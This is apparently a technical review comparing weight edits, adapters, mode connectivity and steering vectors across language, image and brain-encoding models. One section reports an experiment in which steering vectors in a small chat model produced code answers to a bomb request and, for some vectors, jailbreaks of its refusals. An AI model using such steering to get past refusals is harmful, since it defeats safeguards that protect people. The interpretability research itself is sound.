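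Research on regression gives some reason to expect this effect. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) found that a network's last-layer features can shrink to a subspace with as many dimensions as the target, but only when training uses regularization. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) applied the idea to earlier layers. In the brain study, ten components account for 91 percent of the variance in the average prediction of a larger pool of 261 models, so the predictions have few effective dimensions. But nobody has checked whether the adapters' features collapse, and one pass through the data may be too short for that to happen.

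Two runs with the same target can still learn quite different features. If their features differ by an invertible matrix, their predictions can still be identical, provided that each run has its own readout to undo the difference. LoRA's two factors can likewise change without changing the edit. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for a family of models that includes classifiers and language models. Two such models can give almost the same output probabilities even though no linear map takes one model's internal representations close to the other's. The paper also reports large differences between the representations of image classifiers that performed similarly well.

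The theorem does not cover regression or assume that the models start from the same weights. The 15 adapters all start from the same features, which makes such rearrangements less likely.

### Swapping the readouts

If each seed had rearranged the features in its own way, a readout trained with one adapter would work badly with another. Ying and colleagues tested this by swapping readouts between seeds, which lowered the correlation with brain activity by 0.0012. After training, they also recalculated each readout exactly by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). Swapping these readouts lowered the correlation by 0.0024.

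They describe both losses as within the spread between seeds, but both exceed 0.00077, the threshold above which they elsewhere treat differences as distinguishable from seed variation. Still, the losses are only 3 and 7 percent of the adapter's 0.0356 improvement.

The swap is a stricter test than model stitching, an older method that joins parts of two networks with a small trained layer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues that a successful stitch does not necessarily mean the representations are similar. The swap has no trained layer between the adapter and the borrowed readout to translate one set of features into the other.

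But much of the compatibility comes from the original network. At layer 32, the seed-specific part of the features works out to about 0.45 × √(1 − 0.86), or 17 percent of their length, so a readout moved from one seed's network to another's receives mostly the same features as before.

The remaining difference between seeds appears useless for the task. Each seed's prediction deviates from the consensus by about 10 percent of the prediction's length, and the part specific to one model correlates with the measured brain activity at −0.003. Removing this deviation would raise a score of 0.326 to only about 0.328. Consistent with this, averaging models that differ only in their seed stops helping at about 12 models, while adding a model with a different readout or base network still improves accuracy.

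### Later layers that respond to few directions

Agreement could also rise because later layers suppress all but a few changes. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured how strong this suppression is in three language models. For each layer they computed the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input affects its output. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of a small early change on the final residual stream.

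In Llama 3.1 8B, the product over all 32 layers had an effective rank of 6.7, so only about seven of 4,096 directions carried most of the effect. The last layer alone had an effective rank of 436. Training causes much of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank over all layers fell from about 326 before training to 42 near the end. These measurements come from ordinary text and treat each token separately, so they leave out effects that pass between tokens.

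A bottleneck cannot create agreement by itself. Compressing two unrelated changes into seven dimensions typically gives a cosine of about 0.4 in magnitude, but its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average is zero. The average rises only if the changes already share a component and the bottleneck preserves that component better than the rest.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* supports this by comparing the effects of two adapters on activations, across 17 tasks and 18 models. One is a LoRA adapter, and the other is a shift adapter, which adds the same thing for every input. The two were trained independently on the same examples, and their average changes to the activations had a cosine of 0.64. For an untrained LoRA adapter with random weights, the cosine with the shift adapter was only 0.06, even though the random adapter pushed different inputs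 in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.66 between each push and its average.

Nobody has measured the bottleneck in the brain-encoding model. Agreement falls after layer 32, so passing through more layers does not always make effects more similar. This drop is weak evidence against a bottleneck in the earlier layers, because Fernando and Guitchounts found the steepest narrowing early in the network, while late layers pass much of the residual stream through unchanged.

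The number of directions that matter also depends on whether they are counted for one input or across many. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimated that 1,990 of the 2,304 directions (86 percent) at one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B affect the output across many texts. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 545 to well above the possible maximum. Each input could still depend on only a few directions, with different inputs depending on different ones. A seed-specific change that is harmless on one input might then matter on another.

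### Comparing adapters by their effects

Work on a quite different model also supports the advice to compare adapters on activations rather than weights. In *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) trained LoRA adapters on an image model that flags folds, ink and other flaws in microscope slides of tissue. For each pair of adapters, they divided the length of the difference between the two weight edits by the geometric mean of the edits' lengths.

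Two adapters trained on the same data with different seeds were 1.08 to 1.10 apart on this scale, yet they wrongly flagged similar shares of the tissue on clean slides, 1.6 and 1.2 percent. Two adapters trained with the same seed on data selected by different methods were only 0.32 apart, but their error rates were 10.3 and 1.6 percent. Removing ink-marked images from the training data moved an adapter by 0.26 and left its error rate almost unchanged. Distance in weight space therefore did not predict which adapters behaved alike.

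Moutselos and Maglogiannis call the edits from different seeds nearly orthogonal, but a distance of 1.09 between them corresponds to a cosine of about 0.4, or an angle of 66 degrees. Perpendicular edits of equal length would be √2, or about 1.41, times their length apart. The case is still a good example of weight distance failing to track behavior.

Weights still contain information about what an adapter does, but a raw cosine is a crude way to decode it. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict adapters' test accuracy from their weights alone, then used what it had learned to search a mixed collection for adapters suited to a particular task. They argue that the hard part is decoding the information.

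Agreement in the brain study more than doubled between layers 1 and 32, so a comparison of activations means little unless it gives the layer.

### How far the result extends

The layer-by-layer measurements come from one network and one regression task, with four people watching films and television. Ying and colleagues also tested an adapter on people who watched another film at a different site. It improved by 11.1 percentage points of the noise ceiling, the best score possible given the noise in the recordings, compared with 10.7 on the original validation data. This shows that one adapter generalizes, but not that adapters trained with different seeds still agree on new data.

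There is some evidence of agreement on altered inputs. Ying and colleagues replaced the video, audio or text with uninformative averages to find which contributed most to the prediction for each brain region. The top contributor was the same for two seeds in 97.2 percent of regions, and for the unedited and edited models in 74.4 percent. However, the altered clips came from the same television series.

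Behavior could differ on inputs far from the training data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares networks that differ only in the seed of their original training and finds that they fall into separate tiers of generalization after fine-tuning. The 15 brain-encoding adapters share one pretrained network, which removes that source of variation. It remains untested whether they would still agree on inputs unlike film and television, and whether agreement builds up in the same way when a language model learns to generate text.

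## Straight-line paths between edits that share a behavior

Another way to compare two edits is to move gradually through weight space from one edited network to the other, measuring the loss or the behavior along the way. A mode is a set of weights where training has settled, and two networks are mode connected if performance stays good along some path between them. They are linearly mode connected if it stays good along the straight path, which can happen even when the edits are nearly orthogonal.

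### Curved and straight paths

Researchers first found such paths between image classifiers trained from scratch. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. Halfway along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the test error reached 90 percent on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset of small images. This is no better than guessing. They then added one bend to the path. At each training step, they computed the loss at a random point on the bent path and moved the bend to reduce the loss. Loss and error ended up nearly constant along the whole path.

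The networks on such a path differ in their predictions as well as their weights. When Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one endpoint and the network 40 percent of the way along the path, the error fell as much as when they averaged the predictions of the two endpoints.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths independently. They placed a chain of points between two networks and used the gradient to move it into regions of low loss. Any two of the larger networks they connected shared at most 70 percent of their mistakes. They conjectured that all the low-loss weights form a single connected region. If nearly any two trained networks have a curved low-loss path between them, we learn little about what two networks have in common by finding one.

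Straight paths are harder to find. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines for two networks of about equal loss as

barrier = max L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)), for t from 0 to 1.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order. They then measured the barrier, which is the rise in error along the straight line between the copies' final weights. When they split the copies at the start of training, error along this line rose to the level of guessing for all but the smallest network. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 3 percent of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the first 20 percent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger set of images. Two fine-tuning runs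 from one checkpoint share all of pretraining, so this result gives some reason to expect no barrier between them, although fine-tuning also changes the loss function.

Two networks with different random starts can also have a straight, low-loss path between them once the hidden units of one are reordered to match the other's. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), Entezari and colleagues conjectured this in 2022. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa then found reorderings that removed the loss barrier between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were 16 or 32 times as wide as usual. They also constructed a counterexample to the idea that every solution lies in one basin.

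Most of that earlier work concerns image classifiers, and transformers have more symmetries to undo. Tran and colleagues built an alignment method for attention layers in 2026 and found that whether a straight path appears depends on how the model encodes token positions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) connected separately trained language models. Alignment alone left a barrier of about 0.4 on a collection of books, and adding one bend to the path reduced it to about 0.05. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still lists shared early training and alignment as the two settings where researchers usually find straight paths. Edits to one pretrained network belong to the first setting.

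### The midpoint of two orthogonal edits

Let ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ be edits to the same network, both of length ℓ and with cosine ρ. The midpoint of the straight line between the edited networks is the original network plus the edit ½(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂), whose length is

‖½(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)‖ = ℓ√((1 + ρ)/2).

If two orthogonal edits each have length ℓ, the midpoint between the edited networks is about 0.71ℓ from the original weights and the same distance from each edited network. One might therefore expect the midpoint to have lost part of the behavior.

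Suppose, however, that an edit's effect on the outputs, E(ΔW), is linear. Then

E(½ΔW₁ + ½ΔW₂) = ½E(ΔW₁) + ½E(ΔW₂).

If both edits have the effect e, each half-strength edit contributes ½e, so the right-hand side is ½e + ½e = e and the midpoint has the full effect. This calculation does not depend on the cosine between the edits, so a straight path between them can preserve the behavior even when they are orthogonal.

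The missing length comes from the seed-specific parts, which shrink in the average, while any part common to both edits keeps its full strength.

Real effects are only roughly linear. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the effect with respect to the weights, and let d = ΔW₂ − ΔW₁. If H is roughly constant over the region, the midpoint's effect is

E(midpoint) ≈ ½E(ΔW₁) + ½E(ΔW₂) − ⅛dᵀHd.

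The correction depends on the curvature along the difference between the edits. It is small when the edits differ mainly in parts that don't affect behavior, and it can be large otherwise. Three toy behaviors, each a function of two weights, illustrate this. In all three, the edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal and each has an effect of 1.

| The behavior depends on | Effect at either end | Effect at the midpoint (½, ½) |
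|---|---|---|
| w₁ + w₂ | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | ½ |
| w₁ + w₂ − 4w₁w₂ | 1 | 0 |

The angle is 90 degrees in every row, so it cannot predict whether the midpoint keeps the behavior. The length of the edits is a better predictor, because doubling both edits doubles the linear part of the effect but quadruples the quadratic correction. Long training and high learning rates produce longer edits, so they should be the first conditions under which the behavior is lost along the straight path.

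The behavior can also weaken along the path when each run's edited layers communicate through a direction specific to that run. Suppose one run's early-layer edit writes a signal along some direction of the residual stream and its later-layer edit reads that direction, while another run does the same with an orthogonal direction. At the midpoint, each signal is written at half strength and read at half strength, so a quarter of it gets through. Together, the two signals produce half of the original effect.

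The same arithmetic applies to anyone who averages LoRA's factors instead of their products:

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Averaging the factors B and A separately across two runs gives a product that contains each trained edit at a quarter of its strength, plus the cross products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither run trained. Testing the straight line between the edits themselves requires interpolating between the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂.

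### Averaging more than two edits

The midpoint calculation works for any number of edits, which is one reason model averaging can succeed. In a "model soup", engineers fine-tune one network several times with different seeds and settings, then average the resulting weights. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that this improved large image models both on data like the training set and on data unlike it. If effects are linear, the averaged network outputs the average of the separate networks' predictions, using only the compute needed to run one network.

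Linearity also explains why the average can beat its ingredients. Suppose two networks make errors a and b on the same item, and the loss is the squared error. The averaged network makes the error (a + b)/2, and

((a + b)/2)² = ½(a² + b²) − ¼(a − b)².

The loss at the midpoint is below the average of the endpoint losses by ¼(a − b)². This gap is zero when the networks make identical errors and grows as their errors diverge. So a dip in the loss between two networks is a sign that their outputs differ, which fits the complementary strengths that SeedLoRA exploits. More generally, there can be no barrier between any two edits if outputs change linearly along the path and the loss is a convex function of the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

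*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CLIP models fully fine-tuned with plain gradient descent. Each of the three seeds used different training images, with one per class. The straight lines between the final models had no measured barrier on any of the three datasets, and interpolation gave a small gain on Oxford-Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs.

Averaging orthogonal edits can lower accuracy, as it did when Wu and colleagues merged their 7-billion-weight models. *Model Merging* (2026) also describes methods that go beyond straight lines. These methods join several networks through a connected volume of weights and draw an ensemble from it, which improved accuracy and calibration over ordinary ensembles.

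### A test on 18 language models

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* contains the largest test of straight paths between solutions for the same behavior. The test interpolates between shift adapters, which add one constant vector per layer, so every point on the path is a set of directions in activation space rather than a weight edit.

The researchers trained shift adapters for the same behavior with different seeds and scored five equally spaced points on the line between two of them. The score, called adherence, measures how well new answers show the behavior, and the unedited model scores zero. The behaviors included traits, such as answering in French or in bullet points, and rules, such as copying the input or applying a letter cipher. For each line, they divided the lowest score between the ends by the average score at the ends.

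| Ends of the line | Median share kept at the lowest point |
|---|---|
| One trait, two seeds (369 lines, 10 traits) | 100% |
| One rule, two seeds (5 rules) | 98% |
| French, two sources of training answers (11 models) | 98% |
| German, two sources of training answers (11 models) | 98% |
| Spanish, two sources of training answers (11 models) | 100% |
| A trained rule adapter and a random vector of the same length | 0% |

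The weakest rule was the cipher, which still kept 90 percent. The language tests changed more than the seed. One adapter learned from a separate translation model's answers, and the other from the model's own answers when a prompt asked for the language. The two adapters connected in all 33 pairs of model and language, and every line kept at least 86 percent of the endpoint gain. A random vector of the same length connected in none of the pairs.

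That control is easy to pass. A random vector does not produce the behavior, so a line from a working adapter to a random vector must lose the behavior somewhere, even if effects are perfectly linear. The control rules out the possibility that any weight change of this size would make the model answer in French, but it does not show that a line between two working adapters could have lost the behavior.

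The average cosine between adapters for one behavior ranged from 0.13 in Tulu-3-8B-SFT (about 83 degrees) to 0.91 in Gemma-2-2B (about 24 degrees). The Tulu adapters are close to orthogonal, though none of these averages are as low as the cosines between the brain-activity edits. The highest average barrier for any model was only 0.019 on the adherence scale.

The effect of a shift adapter is far from linear in its strength. In separate measurements averaged over four traits and all 18 models, adherence was 0.434 at full strength and 0.077 at half strength. Half an adapter thus gives about 18 percent of the effect, yet adding halves of two different adapters gives nearly all of it. This makes sense if the behavior is a nonlinear function of some linear quantity, such as the component of the push along a shared direction. If two adapters have the same component, their midpoint has it too and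 so produces the same behavior. The midpoint argument requires only that quantity to be linear, not the behavior's response to it.

Rotating an adapter toward a random direction halved adherence for the four traits at an angle of 44 degrees. The loss depended on how much of the trained direction remained, with adherence dropping below half once the component along it was under about 0.70 of the original. The midpoint of two equally long adapters with a cosine of 0.13 has a component of only (1 + 0.13)/2, or 0.57, along each of them. If the other adapter were no better than a random direction, the midpoint should have lost more than half of the behavior. The threshold is a median over all models and may be lower in Tulu, but the comparison suggests that each adapter makes up for some of what the other has lost by the midpoint.

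Turning an adapter toward one trained for another trait did more damage, and half the gain was gone by 26 degrees. Two adapters 83 degrees apart, with no barrier between them, can therefore behave more alike than two that are only 26 degrees apart.

### Straight lines between weight edits to language models

In weight space, the results for language models are more mixed. The simplest line to test runs from the original weights to one edited network. Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Task Vector Descent* because they wanted to keep only a fraction of each edit during continued training. A small SmolLM2 model remained usable along the line even after long supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. The lines from Qwen2.5 models to their programming versions, which had undergone training on the scale of pretraining, had severe barriers. The curvature term predicts such barriers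 for very long edits.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between LoRA experts, adapters that each specialize a language model. The barrier grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 when training lasted five times as long as in the reference run. According to the paper, LoRA's low rank keeps the experts in the basin of the original model.

Low rank alone does not guarantee that the straight path between two edits has low loss. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports a loss peak midway along each straight segment connecting three LoRA solutions for a Qwen 2.5 model. Curved paths between the same solutions avoided the peaks on the training data. The midpoint argument fails here even though all three solutions came from one pretrained network. Interpolating the factors A and B separately makes such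 peaks more likely, because their product then contains cross terms.

The training objective can matter as well. Nikolich and colleagues interpolated between adapters trained on mathematics with different objectives and measured the loss on the correct final answer. The loss rose steadily from 2.06 for the adapter from ordinary supervised training to 4.93 for the one from an offline version of GRPO, and they count the two as lying in one basin. The barrier formula would give a barrier of at least 1.4 here, because it subtracts the average of the losses at the two ends. When those losses differ this much, researchers usually subtract a value interpolated between them instead.

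Along the path from RIFT, another offline objective, to direct preference optimization, the loss rose sharply past the midpoint, from 3.82 to 8.64. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that interpolation destroys the solution. But they measure the loss on the bare answer placed right after the question, and the preference-trained model writes long solutions first, so part of the rise reflects a difference in format.

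### Similar scores with different mechanisms

Fine-tuned models that differ only in their random seed can end up in separate basins. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in data order and in the random starting weights of the final classifier. They did similarly well on ordinary test sentences but differed on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply that the cat scared the dog, but a model that only checks for shared words would answer that it does.

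Juneja and colleagues compared the five best and five worst models on HANS. Straight lines between models in the same group had little or no barrier, while lines between the groups often had a large one. These barriers appeared on the ordinary test data, where the groups looked similar. Across the full set of models, those in the smaller cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while those in the larger one were sensitive to syntax. On a task about duplicate questions, models in the middle of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, so more training would not have brought the groups together.

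The clusters' scores also differed somewhat on the ordinary test. In addition, the models began with different randomly initialized classifiers, whereas edits to one complete language model all start from the same weights. Still, the barrier revealed a difference in behavior that the usual score had largely hidden.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines two models as mechanistically similar if they ignore the same changes to the input. For example, a model that recognizes a fish by its shape ignores a change of background, so it is dissimilar to one that relies on the water. Lubana and colleagues conjectured that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after accounting for the architecture's symmetries. They proved this for a simple network with one hidden layer and tested it on larger ones.

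Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, and networks trained without it used the picture. Curved paths with low loss easily connected the two kinds of network, but straight paths did not, even after they reordered the hidden units.

They also took networks that relied on a box in each image to identify its class and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the new network usually stayed linearly connected to the old one and still relied on the box. In one case, when they swapped the picture but left the box in place, the fine-tuned network still gave the class marked by the box 83.4 percent of the time. That figure fell to 8.8 percent, about the level of guessing, when they added one penalty that forced a barrier between the old and new weights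 and another that pushed the network to treat images with and without the box alike. Both penalties were necessary, so the barrier alone was not enough to stop the network from relying on the box.

The conjecture is that models with similar mechanisms are linearly connected. The Alignment Forum post on path dependence presents it as showing the converse, that linearly connected models use similar mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues explicitly allow for connected models with different mechanisms, and give linear models as an example.

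This can happen in a linear model with two inputs. Suppose the first input describes an object's shape, the second describes its background, and both equal the correct answer, 1 or −1, on every training image. The weights (1, 0) use only the shape, and the weights (0, 1) use only the background. These two weight vectors are orthogonal, but both give the correct answer on every training image, and so does every point on the line between them. The training loss is therefore constant along the line. On a new image where the shape input is 1 and the background input is −1, the output moves from 1 through 0 to −1 along the same line.

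In deeper networks, Lubana and colleagues expect such connections only between mechanisms of similar complexity. In their experiments and those of Juneja and colleagues, connected models generalized alike in most cases, so a flat straight path is some evidence of a shared mechanism. This evidence is weak for small edits, because their nearly linear effects produce a flat path whatever the mechanism. A barrier is stronger evidence that the mechanisms differ, but it isn't conclusive, because two runs that rely on the same input features could still have a barrier between them if they pass the same information between layers along different directions.

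It is unclear how often language models behave like BERT. According to the forum post, fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa and T5, which were pretrained much longer than BERT, usually do connect. The post speculates that large language models would resemble BERT because their developers stop pretraining them long before the loss levels off. The peaks between the Qwen 2.5 solutions fit that prediction well, but the low barriers between LoRA experts do not.

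Lubana and colleagues' definition of mechanistic connectivity suggests a better test than checking that a path is flat on ordinary data. The path must also stay flat on altered inputs for which the candidate mechanisms would give different answers. In the shape and background example, one image with conflicting cues is enough to tell the edits apart. The equivalent for the French adapters would be to score the same straight-line paths on prompts that separate possible reasons for answering in French, such as prompts that explicitly ask for English.

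## Steering vectors that differ in direction but not in effect

Steering vectors are directions in activation space rather than weight space. Like weight edits, steering vectors for one behavior can have nearly the same effect and still point in very different directions. Activation space has far fewer dimensions than weight space, so two random vectors have a larger absolute cosine on average. In 2,048 dimensions that average is 0.018, about 80 times the chance level for the CLIP adapters.

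### More than 800 orthogonal vectors for writing code

In July 2024, a researcher tested an extreme case of this in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The experiment started from a steering vector that made the model answer in Python. When asked how to build a bomb, for example, the steered model wrote a Python class called Bomb. The vector came from an unsupervised search for a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, changed the activations at layer 16 as much as possible.

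The researcher then searched for other vectors with the same effect as the original vector, θ₀. Let h(θ) be the layer-16 activation, averaged over the tokens of one prompt, when the vector θ is added at layer 8. Gradient descent adjusted θ to bring h(θ) close to h(θ₀). After every step, the algorithm removed any component of θ along θ₀ or along a vector it had already found. Each new vector was therefore orthogonal to all the others, apart from rounding error, but could be any length.

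At most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal in this space. The search produced 1,558 before new vectors shrank to zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, usually Python, and they also worked on prompts the search had not used. Some vectors in the 800s gave a mixture of refusal and code. After about the 1,030th, most produced either refusals or jailbreaks (answers to requests the model normally refuses), and after about the 1,300th, nearly all produced refusals. The model's next-token probabilities stayed very close to those under the original vector until about the 700th, when the vectors also began to get shorter.

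The working vectors had a length of about 20, nearly three times that of the original. When the researcher scaled some of them down to length 7, the model refused as usual.

A vector that made the model answer like an alien and one that made it pose science problems each seemed to have about 800 orthogonal counterparts too. This is evidence against an early explanation, that the model stores common concepts, such as code, redundantly in many orthogonal directions. If that were so, rarer concepts should have fewer vectors.

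### Whether the code vectors share a component

Other researchers suggested that every code vector has a small component along a single direction g, and that only this component matters. The bound on a common component limits the cosine that 800 orthogonal vectors can all have with g to 0.035. A vector of length 20 with that cosine has a component of 0.71 along g. The original vector, which has length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.10 to have the same component.

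This account explains the fading. The squared cosines between g and a set of orthogonal vectors cannot add up to more than 1, so each code vector with a component along g limits how closely later ones can align with it. Once the squared cosines for 800 vectors add up to 1, the remaining orthogonal directions have no component along g.

It also makes two surprising predictions. A vector of length 0.7 pointing straight along g, a tenth as long as the original, should make the model write code. So should about one in 18 random vectors of length 20, because their cosines with g have a standard deviation of 0.022 and a cosine above 0.035 is enough at that length. Both predictions would be easy to check, but the researchers did not report either test.

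The average of the first 20 code vectors produced a refusal, although it should have worked as well as a typical code vector if only the component along g matters. The average of the first three produced a jailbreak, and the average of two produced sometimes code, sometimes a refusal and sometimes both.

One objection was that these averages were too short. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is 4.5 for n = 20, and single vectors had already failed at length 7. When the original researcher multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, the model wrote code again. So the code vectors can be combined, but the simplest version of the shared-component account still fails, because it implies that the short average should have worked.

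A quadratic effect fits these results better. Suppose the tendency to write code depends on the sum of the squared components along the 800 vectors. Then a single vector scaled down to length 7 has 12 percent of the full effect, the average of two vectors has 50 percent, the average of 20 has 5 percent, and an average rescaled to the original length has the full effect. No single direction would then be responsible, and any long enough vector in the 800-dimensional subspace they span would produce code.

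Subtracting one code vector from another and rescaling the result would help decide between the two accounts, because a shared component would cancel while a quadratic effect would remain. Both accounts may well be too simple, since rescaled averages worked less reliably for the other behaviors, and averages of the science-problem vectors sometimes jailbroke the model instead.

Another researcher added different code vectors at layer 8 on a prompt about feeding a cat. The resulting activations at layer 16 were nearly collinear, while those from random vectors had low cosine similarities. Some agreement was expected because the search had optimized for matching activations at layer 16, but it had used a different prompt. The effects of orthogonal vectors can therefore converge over eight layers, much as those of the brain-activity adapters did.

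It is unclear whether the model ever uses these directions itself. Vectors of length 20 may push the activations far outside their usual range. The original researcher proposed checking whether the code vectors are present in the residual stream when the model writes code without steering, but did not run that test.

### The argument that steering vectors are not identifiable

A quantity is identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a model's behavior cannot identify a steering vector. They approximate the effect of adding αv to the activations for a prompt x by

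o(x, αv) ≈ o(x, 0) + αJ(x)v,

where o is the vector of logits and J(x) is their Jacobian with respect to the activations. If J(x)v₀ = 0, then v + v₀ changes the logits exactly as v does. The vectors v₀ with this property form the null space of J(x). If the null space contains anything other than zero, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

The mathematics is correct for one prompt, but J depends on the prompt. Two vectors are equivalent on all prompts only if their difference lies in every prompt's null space, and those null spaces may share only the zero vector. The measurements by Fernando and Guitchounts and by Sarkar and Deka are consistent with this concern, since few directions seem to matter for any one token but most may matter across many texts.

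In the linear approximation, steering vectors with the same effect also share the component that produces it. If Jv = Jv′, then v − v′ is in the null space of J, so v and v′ have the same component perpendicular to that space. Behavior therefore determines this component. For example, let J = (1, 0), v = (1, 2) and v′ = (1, −½). These vectors are orthogonal, but they have the same effect because both have a first coordinate of 1.

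#### Adding a random perpendicular vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, such as formality and politeness. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of prompts contrasting high and low levels of it, and defined v as the average difference between the activations. They compared steering with v to steering with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Automatic classifiers scored the trait in the outputs for 100 prompts.

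The comparison used Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, the average absolute d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath count anything below 0.2 as equivalent. Two independent sets of 100 scores from the same distribution would have an average absolute d of about 0.11, so the added vector had almost no detectable effect on the scores.

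But v + v⊥ still contains all of v. If v has length 5 and v⊥ has length 1, the cosine between v and v + v⊥ is 0.98. The test shows that steering still works when a random vector is added to v, which is a much weaker result than showing that a different direction can replace v. The paper also reports no Cohen's d between steered and unsteered outputs. If steering itself changed a score by only 0.2, almost any two vectors would pass the test.

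Some results were above the threshold. With 50 random directions per trait, the average absolute Cohen's d for sentiment was 0.29 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama. In a separate test on different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to extract the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the high variance of the classifiers' scores. However, d is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, so more variable scores make d smaller for a given difference.

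#### Two extraction methods

A more demanding test compared v with the first principal component of the same activations, the direction along which they vary most. This second vector is not built to include v. Across ten combinations of trait and model, the cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, and the absolute d between their effects stayed below 0.27.

All of these pairs are related, since even the smallest cosine, 0.08 in 4,096 dimensions, is about five standard deviations from zero. The negative values are hard to interpret because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, chooses the sign by flipping the component if examples without the trait project further along it than examples with the trait.

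The value of −0.54 is for sentiment in Llama, where Venkatesh and Kurapath found a d of only 0.19 between the two vectors. They consider this their most striking case. If the effect of steering depended mainly on the component along v, the two vectors should push sentiment in opposite directions. The scores could be similar because the vectors produce the same sentiment in different ways, or because neither vector changed the scores much. A comparison with unsteered outputs would distinguish these explanations.

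#### The size of the null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that between 86 and 94 percent of activation space has no effect on the outputs. They based this on activations from 200 prompts rather than on the Jacobian, counting the directions along which the activations varied appreciably. They found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. With only 200 samples, the count could not have exceeded 200, so the method would have classed at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as having no effect, whatever their real effect. The published percentages also don't match the stated formula. They equal 1 minus the count divided by 1,000. Dividing by the number of dimensions, as the formula specifies, would give 93 to 99 percent.

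A direction that the activations don't use can still affect the outputs. A weight edit can change how a layer maps unused input directions without changing its outputs, but a steering vector can add a component along those directions. For example, if the inputs to a layer with weight matrix W are always multiples of e₁, adding e₂ to the input changes the output by We₂, which may be large. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions the activations don't use are the same as the directions that don't affect the outputs.

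#### The logits

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared logits, this time with v⊥ the same length as v. They measured the distance between the logits under v and those under v + v⊥, then divided it by the distance between the logits under v and those under a random vector of the same length. The ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama. They take values below 1 to confirm that the equivalence extends to the output distribution.

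Differences in step length alone would produce such ratios. Going from v to v + v⊥ is a step of length ‖v‖, while going from v to a random vector of the same length is a step of about √2‖v‖, because the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is almost exactly the result for Qwen. Llama's lower ratios suggest that v affects its logits more than a random direction does.

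The logit distances are evidence against the claim that v and v + v⊥ produce the same outputs. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the logits by 43.7, and adding v⊥ moved them by another 40.9. Across the five traits, v⊥ shifted Qwen's logits by 0.85 to 1.05 times as much as steering did, and Llama's by 0.54 to 0.84 times. These distances may overstate the change in behavior, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but they still don't support equivalence. More plausibly, a random vector can change many aspects of the output without changing the trait that a classifier measures.

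### Extracting a vector again

Repeating the extraction is another way to test whether a steering vector is unique. Whether it yields the same direction depends on what changes between attempts.

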